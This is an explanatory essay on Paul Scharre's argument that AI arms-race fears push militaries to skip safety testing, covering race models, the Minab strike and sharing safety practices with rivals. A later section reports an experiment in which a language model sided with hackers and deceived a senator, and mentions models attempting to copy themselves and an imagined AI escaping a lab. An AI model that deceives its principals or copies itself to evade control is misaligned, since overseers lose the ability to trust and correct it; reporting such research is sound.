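# Paul Scharre's case for sharing AI safety practices with rival militaries

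## What did Scharre argue in "Killer Apps"?

*Killer Apps: The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race* is an essay by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, published in the May/June 2019 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. It deals with the competition between states to use artificial intelligence (AI) for military and intelligence purposes. Scharre argued that belief in a race will push every country to put unsafe systems into service, and that this, rather than falling behind, is the real danger for each of them. Although states seldom mind if an enemy's weapons fail, he concluded that the United States should work on AI safety with other states, including hostile ones.

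Scharre served in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, with several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. He told TIME in 2023 that his interest in robots began in 2007, when his unit came across a roadside bomb in Iraq and a small robot arrived instead of the technician in a heavy suit he had expected. He later led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *Paul Scharre*, his official biography at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He has worked at CNAS, a think tank on military affairs, since he left the Pentagon in 2013, and is now its executive vice president.

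Scharre was responding to a series of official statements on AI. In 2017, Russian president Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In early 2019, the White House released its American AI Initiative and the US Department of Defense published an AI strategy. By then, more than a dozen governments had announced national AI programmes.

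Scharre argued that AI endangers the countries that win the competition as well as those that lose it. He still expected whichever country led in AI to gain economic and military advantages, and he took China seriously as a competitor, noting that five of the ten best-funded AI start-ups of 2018 were Chinese. He thought the United States could keep its lead in AI and still lose its military edge, because Chinese firms' inventions would pass more easily to the Chinese armed forces, while employees of Google and Microsoft were objecting to their companies' contracts with the Pentagon.

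### The argument step by step

Scharre's argument relies mainly on two terms. The first, test and evaluation, means checking, before and during use, that a military system does what it should under realistic and hostile conditions. This requires more than comparing the system with its specification, because a system can meet every requirement and still fail in a situation the specification's writers never thought of, or against an enemy who is trying to make it fail.

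In a race to the bottom on safety, competitors each cut testing and safeguards to deploy sooner, and all of them end up with more dangerous systems. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) explains that each actor rushes because it knows that if it holds back, a competitor may reap the benefits of going first. Such a race can happen even when none of the competitors is reckless by temperament.

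With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems are powerful but unreliable. They fail abruptly outside the conditions for which their makers prepared them, and an adversary can bring the failure about on purpose.
2. Testing an AI system often takes more time and money than testing traditional military hardware, and no test can guarantee that a complex system will work in the field.
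3. A government that believes a rival is rushing ahead therefore has a motive to cut its own testing short.
4. Accidents with the untested system can harm everyone involved, including the state that deployed it.
5. So a state can win the race and still suffer for the way in which it won.

To illustrate the temptation to cut testing, Scharre imagined a government developing an AI system that could break into its adversaries' computer networks undetected. The first government to deploy such a system would gain a huge advantage. This government worries that an adversary is building something similar and might deploy it first if testing continues, so it stops the tests and releases the tool. Scharre did not describe the accident that might follow, but a program that spreads by itself could reach networks its makers never meant to touch, including their own.

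The adversary's tool does not have to exist for this scenario to happen. Scharre said that even if other countries are nowhere near a breakthrough, the perception that they are rushing ahead could be enough to make a government skip its tests. Two governments could both do this because each wrongly believed it was falling behind the other.

Scharre's argument depends on a condition he left unstated. A government that deploys an untested system bears part of the risk itself, so it will cut testing only where the expected gain from going first outweighs the added danger to itself. It need not consider the danger to everyone else, which economists call an externality. *International Races for Risky Technologies* cites a long literature in which externalities and competition together lead to greater risk-taking. The temptation should be weak where going first brings little, or where an accident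 would mainly harm the state that caused it. Scharre's argument therefore applies better to a hacking tool that works best before anyone expects it than to a logistics program, which is a poor case for it.

"Killer Apps" gave plenty of evidence that AI systems are unreliable. Most of the advances Scharre described came from machine learning, in which a system derives its rules of behaviour from data rather than from a programmer. Such a system can go wrong when the world differs from the data. It can also do what its task literally specifies but miss the purpose. Scharre cited a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell so that it would never lose. Attackers can exploit differences between what a person sees and what the machine registers, using altered inputs called adversarial examples. Researchers made a plastic turtle with faint swirls in its shell that an object-recognition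 system classified as a rifle. Others stuck a few small black and white squares on a stop sign, and a neural network (a program loosely modelled on nerve cells) classified it as a speed-limit sign. Attackers could produce adversarial examples without access to the target system's training data or algorithm, and in 2019 nobody had a complete defence against them.

Scharre used an example from conventional weapons to show the limits of testing. F-22 fighter jets suffered a computer crash the first time they flew across the International Date Line, and it nearly left them stranded over the Pacific. The F-22 is among the most expensive aircraft the United States has ever built, yet its testers missed a fault triggered by an ordinary change of date. The example is stronger because it involves conventional software. If testing missed such a fault there, it is unlikely to catch every fault in machine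 learning systems, whose own designers often cannot explain what they do.

Scharre also cites a 2018 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, that American weapons systems had many cybersecurity flaws that an attacker could exploit with "relatively simple tools and techniques". Programme managers at the Department of Defense had not known about the problems, and they dismissed the findings, saying the tests were unrealistic. Scharre fairly concluded that governments do come to rely on powerful and unsafe technology. But nothing in his account suggests that fear of a rival made the managers inattentive and defensive. A military can field insecure systems through neglect, and easing the rivalry would not fix that.

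This leaves the third step, which the whole argument depends on, with the least support. Scharre backed the claim that competition makes governments cut testing with the imagined hacking tool and a remark that the same thing had already happened in the self-driving car industry. He named no military programme that had shortened its tests for fear of a rival. He kept to the claim in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), where he denied outright that an AI arms race exists but warned that the perception of one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

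### What the essay recommended

Scharre made four recommendations to the US government. The first was that the White House should put more money into safety research as part of the American AI Initiative and ask Congress for additional funds. Companies were spending billions of dollars on AI, but for commercial uses. The government could build on the model of AI Next, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which was due to spend $2 billion over five years, much of it on the weaknesses of existing systems.

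Scharre also argued that agencies should test whether a system keeps working when an adversary is trying to defeat it, not only whether it meets its design specifications. Computer simulation could help, as it did for makers of autonomous cars. Waymo had driven about ten million miles on public roads in total, and it covered the same distance every day in simulation. Scharre asked the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to set up red teams, which play the attacker to find a system's weak points before it goes into use.

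Scharre's third request was that officials tone down their talk of an AI arms race. He argued that such talk encourages adversaries to cut corners and so helps bring the race about. His example was Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's chief official for research and engineering, who had said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it. Scharre was bothered that Griffin showed no concern for the risks of joining one.

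His fourth recommendation was cooperation with other states, "even hostile ones", to make AI safe. The demand sounds sweeping, and its actual content is modest. Scharre asked the United States to do three things:

- work with allies and adversaries to raise international funding for AI safety;
- open discussions with China and Russia on whether some uses of AI carry unacceptable risks of escalation or loss of control;
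- discuss with them what countries can do jointly to improve safety.

The last item is a subject for talks, with no programme attached. In "Killer Apps", Scharre did not propose that the United States give a rival its testing methods, test data or results. The specific proposals to open up testing practices came later, from his work with the political scientist Michael Horowitz, including a list of confidence-building measures that the two published in 2021.

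"Killer Apps" hints at the idea of sharing safety practices with rivals. Scharre granted that international cooperation on new technologies has a mixed record, but gave two precedents from the nuclear age. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit certain delivery systems for warheads that both considered destabilising. The United States also encouraged other countries to adopt safeguards against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, an allusion to the coded locks called permissive action links. Encouraging safeguards differs from ordinary arms control like the first agreement, in which each side gives something up, because it leaves the other side's weapons in place and makes them safer.

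Scharre has since seen some progress on talks with China. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) called this a valuable first step.

In July 2019, within about three months of the essay's publication, a journal of Taiwan's defence ministry printed it in Chinese as *人工智慧軍備競賽危機* (2019), roughly "The AI Arms Race Crisis". Scharre had called China "a global powerhouse in AI", but the translator used 霸主, which is closer to "overlord" or "hegemon". This made China sound somewhat further ahead than Scharre had, in an essay that worries about rhetoric and the harm of believing a rival is ahead. The printing doesn't show that the essay influenced anyone's policy, though the ministry, which has an obvious stake in the rivalry, presumably thought it was worth its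 officers' time.

### The "robot uprising"

Early in the essay, Scharre wrote that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans. He meant that people would misuse AI or deploy it carelessly. He included "loss of control" among the subjects he wanted to raise with China and Russia, but there the phrase most naturally refers to military systems that misfire, not to machines that pursue their own aims.

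Scharre dismissed the danger of rogue AI in 2019, but his view has changed a good deal since. In 2023 he told TIME that he did not know why more people weren't worried, and that some AI systems might be too dangerous to build. He admitted that this was a minority opinion among national security professionals. In a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said the safety of the most capable AI systems was his top priority for international rules, above autonomous weapons, because the risks might be much bigger. He was struck by an experiment by Apollo Research, an independent group that tests AI models. The group had a language model screen a US senator's emails, then sent it a message from supposed hackers who threatened to publish the senator's correspondence if the senator learned of the break-in. With the right prompting, the model went along with the hackers and deceived the senator.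 Scharre again favoured test and evaluation. He would break the fear of rogue AI down into particular behaviours, such as deception, drifting goals or resistance to correction, and test for each of them.

He went further in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He thought it "kind of bonkers" to doubt that AI at or above human level could transform society within a few decades. He took seriously the possibility that AI-driven malware might adapt to its defenders, and he noted that language models had already occasionally attempted to copy themselves. In his experience, security experts will spend days on a detailed scenario of nuclear war with China, but if someone describes an AI agent escaping from a laboratory and taking down the power grid, they say that person has watched too many films, as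 they did about drone swarms fifteen years earlier.

By 2025, Scharre had added loss of control over AI to the dangers he saw in how people use it, and had extended his case for cooperation to cover it. He was still most frightened by threats from humans, who could use AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He also had little patience with stories in which a machine reaches human intelligence and can then, for no stated reason, do anything. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should spread norms of safety, testing and evaluation for military AI around the world, since accidents benefit no one, and that leading laboratories should likewise show others how they guard against loss of control. He thought this was urgent because the technology spreads so fast that "today's frontier system is tomorrow's commodity system".

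## Does competition lead militaries to field unsafe AI?

There is good evidence that militaries cut their testing. Scharre's argument also requires that they do so because they fear a rival, and there is much less evidence for that. The phrase "arms race", which Scharre used in the title of "Killer Apps" and rejected two years later, has made this question harder to judge.

### Is it an arms race?

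Within two weeks of the essay's publication in April 2019, Heather Roff, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) that the arms race frame is inaccurate and potentially dangerous. The journal's editors added that AI is many technologies, and that most of its uses are probably not military. In "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory", Scharre quoted Roff with approval. He wrote that AI is less like a missile or a tank than like electricity or the internal combustion engine. Countries may well be racing to adopt it across their economies, and the industrial revolution suggests that the winners could gain a lot of power, but most of this technology race has nothing to do with arms.

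Scharre also applied a stricter definition of an arms race, which the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. The countries must also be roughly equal in strength, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal spending growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 20 or 25%. Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions on strength and interdependence, but not the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal 2020, or 0.7% of the total.

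Wallace's threshold is a growth rate for whole military budgets, while Scharre's 0.7% is AI's share of one budget in one year. Spending that small could double in a year and add less than 1% to the total. So Scharre's figure shows that AI was not driving an arms race in Wallace's sense, but it doesn't show how fast military AI spending was growing.

Scharre's conclusion that the United States and China are not in an arms race still held in 2025. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), American military spending fell by 7.5% that year, to $954 billion. China's rose by 7.4%, to an estimated $336 billion, an increase above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for an arms race.

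For fiscal 2027, however, the Trump administration, which has renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War, asked for $1.45 trillion, a 42% increase according to the defence publisher Janes. The trade news site MeriTalk counted $58.5 billion of this for AI and joint command and control, about 4% of the request. The largest part of that, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), is $46 billion for AI infrastructure, much of it computing centres. Another $53.6 billion would go on drones and defences against them. Trimble, in *Debrief*, put the request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group at $54.6 billion, which presumably overlaps with the drone money. The group started in late 2025 with $225 million.

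The $58.5 billion is a request, and it is not directly comparable to the $5 billion of 2020, which covered only research and development. The $46 billion and the $53.6 billion are both part of a $350 billion portion that depends on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget measures through Congress. In September 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the funds for drones and AI as requested. In mid-October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). Without the $350 billion, the increase would be about 8% before inflation, calculated from the figure in Janes. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee backs almost exactly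 the sum the president sought in the regular annual bill and warns against relying on "one-time infusions of cash alone".

If Congress grants the whole request, the United States will easily pass Wallace's threshold. But an arms race requires a second country to pass it too, and China's 7.4% falls short. Much of the American money would also go to things like munitions and critical minerals. So on this test there is still no AI arms race. However, Scharre's supporting remark that military AI spending was "nowhere near large enough" to count as one looks much weaker than it did in 2021. In the interview with Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and preferred the term "adoption competition", meaning a contest won by the organisation that manages to put the technology to use.

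### The security dilemma

Scharre described a security dilemma rather than an arms race. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to become safer make other states less safe, and they respond. The idea is an old one in international relations, and Scharre took his definition from a 1978 article by Robert Jervis. As the political scientist Charles Glaser pointed out, a state may gain from making a rival feel less secure, because the rival may be easier to deter. But the rival's response can leave both sides worse off. They may spend heavily and end up with the balance they started from, or they may change the nature of war in a way that suits neither. Scharre's example was poison gas. Germany became interested in gas partly because it feared French work on it, and in the First World War gas made soldiers on both sides suffer more without giving either side much of an advantage.

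Scharre feared that AI would lead states to compete on speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if its competitors delegated decisions to machines and those decisions came faster, "even if they're bad". Each side might automate more of its forces to keep up, until commanders could no longer follow or stop the fighting. Automated trading has similarly contributed to financial crashes in which prices swing within moments. Financial regulators responded with circuit breakers that temporarily halt trading, but states at war have no regulator to impose a pause.

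A race to the bottom on safety is the same dilemma applied to when a system enters service, and it can happen without abnormal military spending. Skipping a test saves money, if anything, so a government could do what Scharre feared in a year when its military spending fell. The argument about spending therefore matters less to his case than its prominence in the debate suggests.

### What formal models find

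*International Races for Risky Technologies* belongs to a literature of formal models of technology races. In these models, each competitor can trade safety for speed, and the main finding is that risk rises when a small lead decides the outcome.

Suppose two equally capable states are developing the same system. The first to finish gains 100, and the other gains nothing. Each state can test its system fully or skip the tests. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips, it wins 90% of the time where a small lead decides the outcome, and 55% of the time where a small lead matters little. An untested system may have an accident that destroys everything the winner gained. The table shows one state's expected gain.

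| | Small lead decides, 20% accident risk | Small lead matters little, 20% accident risk | Small lead decides, 50% accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only this state skips | 72 | 44 | 45 |
| Only the rival skips | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| Both skip | 40 | 40 | 25 |

When a small lead decides the outcome and the accident risk is 20%, skipping testing is better for each state whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, a state can expect 72 by skipping and 50 by testing. If the rival skips, it can expect 40 by skipping and 10 by testing. Both states therefore skip and can expect 40 each, though they would have had 50 each if both had tested. If a small lead matters little, testing is better whatever the rival does, so both states test.

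The case with a 50% accident risk comes closest to Scharre's worry about perceptions. A state does better by testing if it expects its rival to test (50 against 45), and by skipping tests if it expects its rival to skip them (25 against 10). A mistaken belief about the rival is therefore enough to start the race, and calmer official language might prevent it. But at an accident risk of 20%, a government would skip its tests even if it were certain that its rival was testing carefully, so a change of tone would not help. Scharre's advice to stop talking about an arms race therefore works only if the danger to the state that hurries is large and its government knows this. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the related point about AI in general that people can plainly be racing even when going fast is not clearly in their own selfish interest.

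Whether states test also depends on what they know about each other's progress. If one is so far ahead that it will win 95% of the time regardless of who skips tests, and skipping carries a 20% accident risk, the leader's expected payoff is 95 if it tests and 76 if it skips. The laggard's is 5 or 4, so both will test. Revealing their capabilities would therefore encourage testing if the two had wrongly believed they were level. But if they had wrongly believed one was far ahead, learning that they were level would lead both to skip tests. This is a reason to treat openness about testing separately from openness about capability.

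### Skipped tests without a rival

The numbers in such a model are invented, so finding out whether real militaries skip tests requires historical evidence. Scharre relied mainly on the histories of two aircraft. One of them, the V-22 Osprey, takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. The programme had planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor that descends too fast sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. The Government Accountability Office found that "schedule pressures" had led the programme to carry out only 33. In April 2000 vortex ring state brought down a V-22 and killed 19 people. The programme's manager later said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could.

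The other aircraft is the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief buyer of weapons, later called this "acquisition malpractice".

In the V-22 case, a rich military with long experience of testing left out two thirds of the tests for a hazard it already knew about, to meet a budget deadline. Scharre did not connect either aircraft's schedule to fear of a foreign competitor. The cases still make his claim more plausible, because a military that cuts tests to meet a domestic deadline might well cut them when it believes it is racing a foreign competitor. But this is an inference from two aircraft, and neither is an AI system.

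Scharre noted that the Pentagon never decided that the V-22 was worth 30 lives. Nobody knew the accident rate in advance, and the tests were meant to reveal it. He added that organisations under pressure can distort their own view of a risk, as sociologists have argued about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The states in the table know that their accident risk is 20% or 50%, whereas a real programme manager has to guess and has an incentive to guess low.

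Scharre accepted much of a sensible objection to this argument, which is that militaries seem unlikely to rush recklessly. They want weapons that work and forces that stay under their control. They often build equipment to be sturdier than its commercial equivalent, even if that makes it heavier or harder to use. They also tend to adopt technology slowly, and lag well behind private companies in information technology.

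Scharre replied that adopting a technology has many stages, and a military can move slowly through some and rush others. The F-35 took 25 years from first concept to first operational deployment, yet its makers still started production too early. So a slow bureaucracy doesn't prevent poor testing. Militaries also tolerate accidents more than most civilian employers would. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces.

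The reply shows convincingly that a slow institution can act in haste, but not that competition causes it to. One of Scharre's own examples points the other way. American submariners spent much of the Cold War shadowing Soviet submarines, yet they have an extremely low accident rate, which he attributed to strict procedures. The Soviet and later Russian submarine force had far more accidents, so safety standards differed greatly between two sides of the same competition.

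### Haste and reliability since 2025

The Pentagon's ability to test AI was already poor when Scharre wrote in 2021. RAND Corporation researchers had found in 2019 that the Pentagon's methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications were safe and performed well. The AI that militaries use has changed a lot since then, and official policy now pushes for using it quickly.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement on testing, contracting or hiring that is not set by law. It also requires the department to adopt the most capable commercial models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum in June named assurance, meaning that systems are reliable and controllable, as one of four pillars, but it made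 no office responsible for the work and directed no money to it. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the means to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly.

Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark that measures how often language models make things up, as evidence on reliability. Leading models gave false answers to between roughly 27 and 85% of short factual questions, and invented details about things that do not exist up to 94% of the time. HalluLens dates from the spring of 2025, and the models that have since replaced those it tested may well do better. But a general-purpose model does many tasks and its makers keep changing it, so last year's tests are a poor guide to this year's version, and thirty days is a short time to find out where a new one fails. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that officers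 may defer too readily to a fluent recommendation that comes with exact coordinates.

The Pentagon has given a board the power to waive tests of AI systems, and it presents its hurry as a response to rivals. The Department of War asked for $500 million for a set of showcase AI projects on the ground that it must "stay ahead of our adversaries". This is closer than either aircraft to the evidence that would support Scharre's argument, but the power to waive tests doesn't show that any test has been waived. The department is also still slow. By Kane and Chaudhry's account, it missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of those projects. Scharre described the same combination of slow delivery and permission to skip steps in the F-35.

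The war with Iran has been the largest public trial of military AI so far. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that ran Anthropic's language model Claude. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. One of the buildings hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Klare reports more than 170 dead.

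How far AI was to blame is in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and ordinary human error a more likely one. Semafor's sources held the view stated in its headline, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers working from outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a report that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders.

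Later reports point more towards haste. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited three sources who had told CNN that the targeting platform carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) made a stronger claim in its headline than in its text. The unreleased Pentagon review reportedly named reliance on Palantir's system as one cause, alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not published its findings as of 26 November.

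If the CNN account is right, Minab is a grave case of haste in using a military AI system, but it only partly fits Scharre's argument. The software apparently gave the right warning and people overrode it. A realistic trial of the whole process, including its unconnected databases and hurried reviewers, might have saved the school, but more testing of the software alone would not have. The pressure came from the pace of the campaign rather than a race with Iran to field AI, which fits Scharre's 2021 warning that the danger of shortcuts could become "particularly acute in wartime". The haste harmed Iranian civilians and did comparatively little harm to the military that had hurried, which weakens the self-interested reason for care on which Scharre's appeal to governments depends.

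Two former officials who spoke to O'Connor blamed the way militaries use such tools. Steven Feldstein, once a deputy assistant secretary of state, said that operators have very little time to review each target, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, said that unchallenged false assumptions often caused such harm, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster. He thought it mattered less whether a person or a machine made the decision than whether anyone checked the result afterwards. He said militaries could have tools that help prevent civilian deaths, but they rarely ask for them.

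## Can a state make a rival's systems safer without making the rival stronger?

A military that tests its AI systems well will have fewer accidents, but its weapons will also work more often. "Killer Apps" did not address this problem. Horowitz and Scharre discussed it two years later in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), where they examined three ways states could open up their testing or share safety research. They offered these as "preliminary concepts" for research and discussion, and said they were not advocating any of them.

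### Three measures and their cost

Under the first measure, a government would publish how its armed forces test AI without revealing what any particular system can do. The United States already treats legal reviews of new weapons this way. It urges other countries to review their weapons strictly but doesn't release its own reviews of specific weapons. Horowitz and Scharre thought that this precedent made American support more likely and that other countries might take part to learn from the US military.

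States could also agree on common standards for testing military AI. Nobody could enforce them or verify that a state was following them, but like-minded governments would share an idea of what good testing involves. The third measure, joint civilian research on AI safety, would exclude the armed forces. Horowitz and Scharre compared it to the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, when an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. That mission was meant to get civilian scientists from the two countries working together.

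Horowitz and Scharre raised the main objection themselves. If these measures succeed, potential adversaries will learn more about testing military AI and may field more effective weapons as a result. Civilian research has the same drawback, because knowledge about AI can be used for many purposes. They proposed sharing high-level information about how a military organises its testing, while withholding technical information that would help an adversary test better. They also proposed choosing the subjects of civilian research carefully. They left open whether an adversary with better AI is more dangerous than one with unsafe AI.

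This answer is only partial, because it limits how much safer the rival's systems become as well as how much stronger the rival gets. Suppose a rival's drones fail to recognise targets in snow. An organisation chart of the Pentagon's test offices won't help the rival find this fault, but a good test method would. The rival would then fix it, and its drones would hit fewer bystanders and more of their intended targets. Advice on testing also doesn't help a military that knows how to test but decides not to, as the managers of the V-22 did. Openness could still help if it reassured a government that its rival was testing carefully, since fear that a rival is rushing is one reason to rush.

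### A worked example

Some invented numbers show what the decision depends on. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival's AI systems will cause a serious accident, and that the accident would cost the state that is thinking of sharing 1,000 units of whatever it values. Sharing its testing practices would lower the chance to 1%. The expected benefit is one percentage point of 1,000, or 10. Sharing therefore pays if a stronger rival costs the state less than 10. In general, it pays when

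(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident before and after sharing, L is the loss from an accident, and C is the cost of facing a stronger rival.

C depends heavily on the chance of war. If the chance of war with the rival is 5%, and the rival's better weapons would make that war worse by 200, then C is 10, which cancels the benefit of sharing. If the chance is 1%, C is 2 and sharing is clearly worthwhile. Two officials who agree on every technical question could still disagree about sharing because one thinks war is more likely.

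L includes only the losses of the state that shares. That state benefits when a rival's missile fails in battle, and it loses little from an accident on the rival's training ground. But a rival's drone that opens fire by mistake in a crisis could start a war that neither side wanted. The self-interested case for sharing is therefore strongest for systems that might start a war by accident, and much weaker for military AI in general.

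The calculation so far assumes that the rival deploys as many systems as before. Suppose it has ten, each with a 0.2% chance of causing an accident, for a total risk of about 2%. Outside help halves the risk of each system to 0.1%, but the rival now trusts its systems more and deploys thirty, so the total risk rises to about 3%. The state that shared its practices expected to gain 10 but loses 10, not counting the harm from a stronger rival. Halving the risk per system lowers the total only if the number of systems less than doubles.

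RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a January 2025 commentary, warned that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" with Chinese organisations could help them "drive faster and more dangerously". RAND did not estimate how strongly a military would respond in this way, and whether sharing does more good than harm can depend on the strength of that response.

### Sharing nuclear locks

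States have had to decide before whether to help a rival make its nuclear weapons safer. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used archives and 20 interviews to study four cases. Three of the cases concern permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. These locks are attractive to share with an enemy because they don't increase a weapon's range or explosive power.

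| Country | Period | Technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Simple permissive action links | Shared it |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex permissive action links | Withheld it |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex permissive action links | Withheld it |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex security for warheads | Shared it |

The degree of hostility doesn't explain this pattern. The Soviet Union received help in the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises, while Pakistan did not, even after becoming an American partner in the war in Afghanistan.

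Ding's explanation is that simple and complex safety technologies have to be shared differently. Americans could explain the early locks without revealing anything sensitive about their weapons. More complex technology requires tacit knowledge, which specialists can pass on only by working together, and this gives each side a closer look at the other's secrets. The recipient may also refuse help, fearing that the supplier has built in a back door (a hidden way of disabling the weapons) or that the work will expose its arsenal's design and weaknesses. American and Russian specialists had built enough trust through earlier exchanges to overcome these fears. The United States had not built such trust with China or Pakistan.

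Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and American officials had other reasons for their refusals. RAND notes that they feared better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which might raise the overall risk. This is the same worry as the seatbelt effect, and it arose even for locks, which seem as purely protective as any technology.

Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that his predecessor Harold Agnew visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 and came home with a request for help with permissive action links. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia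 might have given China the help instead. If so, China got the help anyway, and by refusing, the United States missed a chance to work with the people who looked after Chinese warheads.

Hecker's group concluded that China relied more on careful handling than on safe design to prevent warhead accidents. Its warheads apparently lacked a standard protection against a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosive accidentally went off at a single point. Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, build trust, and move on to weapons safety later. But the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials, and officials from half a dozen agencies supervised it. The American laboratories lost the close ties they had formed with Chinese weapons scientists. The exchanges ended in 1999 because of the Cox Report, in which a congressional committee accused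 China of stealing American warhead designs.

All this fits Ding's argument about trust, though Hecker is defending a programme he helped found. He believes that cooperation helped make China a responsible nuclear state, and that Americans exaggerate how much of China's arsenal came from theft.

Hecker also gives the sceptics good evidence. In October 1994 his Chinese hosts told him they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. They carried one out that same week without his knowledge. According to a history by Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, that test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. China claimed an important safety improvement, an explosive that is hard to set off by accident, only after a test in July 1996. The same series of tests thus served both safety and military strength, and the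 visitors could not tell how much it served each purpose.

The other evidence comes from the American satellite company Loral, whose dealings with China helped prompt the Cox investigation. China launched American civilian satellites on its own rockets. The later charge against Loral was that China had gained "significant benefit" in making those rockets more reliable and, by extension, in guiding its ballistic missiles. Loral paid $14 million to settle. Help with testing military AI would resemble this case more than it would resemble a lock, because making a rocket more reliable also makes it more effective as a missile.

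### Where the comparison with AI fails

An engineer can add a lock to a weapon without improving the warhead because the lock is a separate part, but many methods of making AI safer work on the same thing that makes it useful. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This method can teach a model the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party as well as it can teach respect for freedom and equality. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train it for them. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These are no safer than the old ones, but they are useful to Chinese developers who cannot buy the most advanced chips.

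The United States also had working locks before it shared them, but it has no comparable finished product for AI. Kane and Chaudhry found that the Pentagon has yet to build the means to evaluate the models it is adopting. Unlike a lock, which stays in place once fitted, an AI model needs testing again with each new version. Help with AI safety would therefore have to continue for years, which makes the trust that Ding described more important and harder to keep.

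Tacit knowledge is easier to share in AI than in nuclear weapons, whose specialists work in a few secret laboratories. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese AI researchers collaborate with each other more than those of any other two countries do. Much of the kind of knowledge that was hard to pass on in the nuclear cases is therefore already moving between the two countries, which reduces what secrecy can achieve. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of what American researchers know, so that withholding it may only delay them, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up.

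### Which subjects are safest to share?

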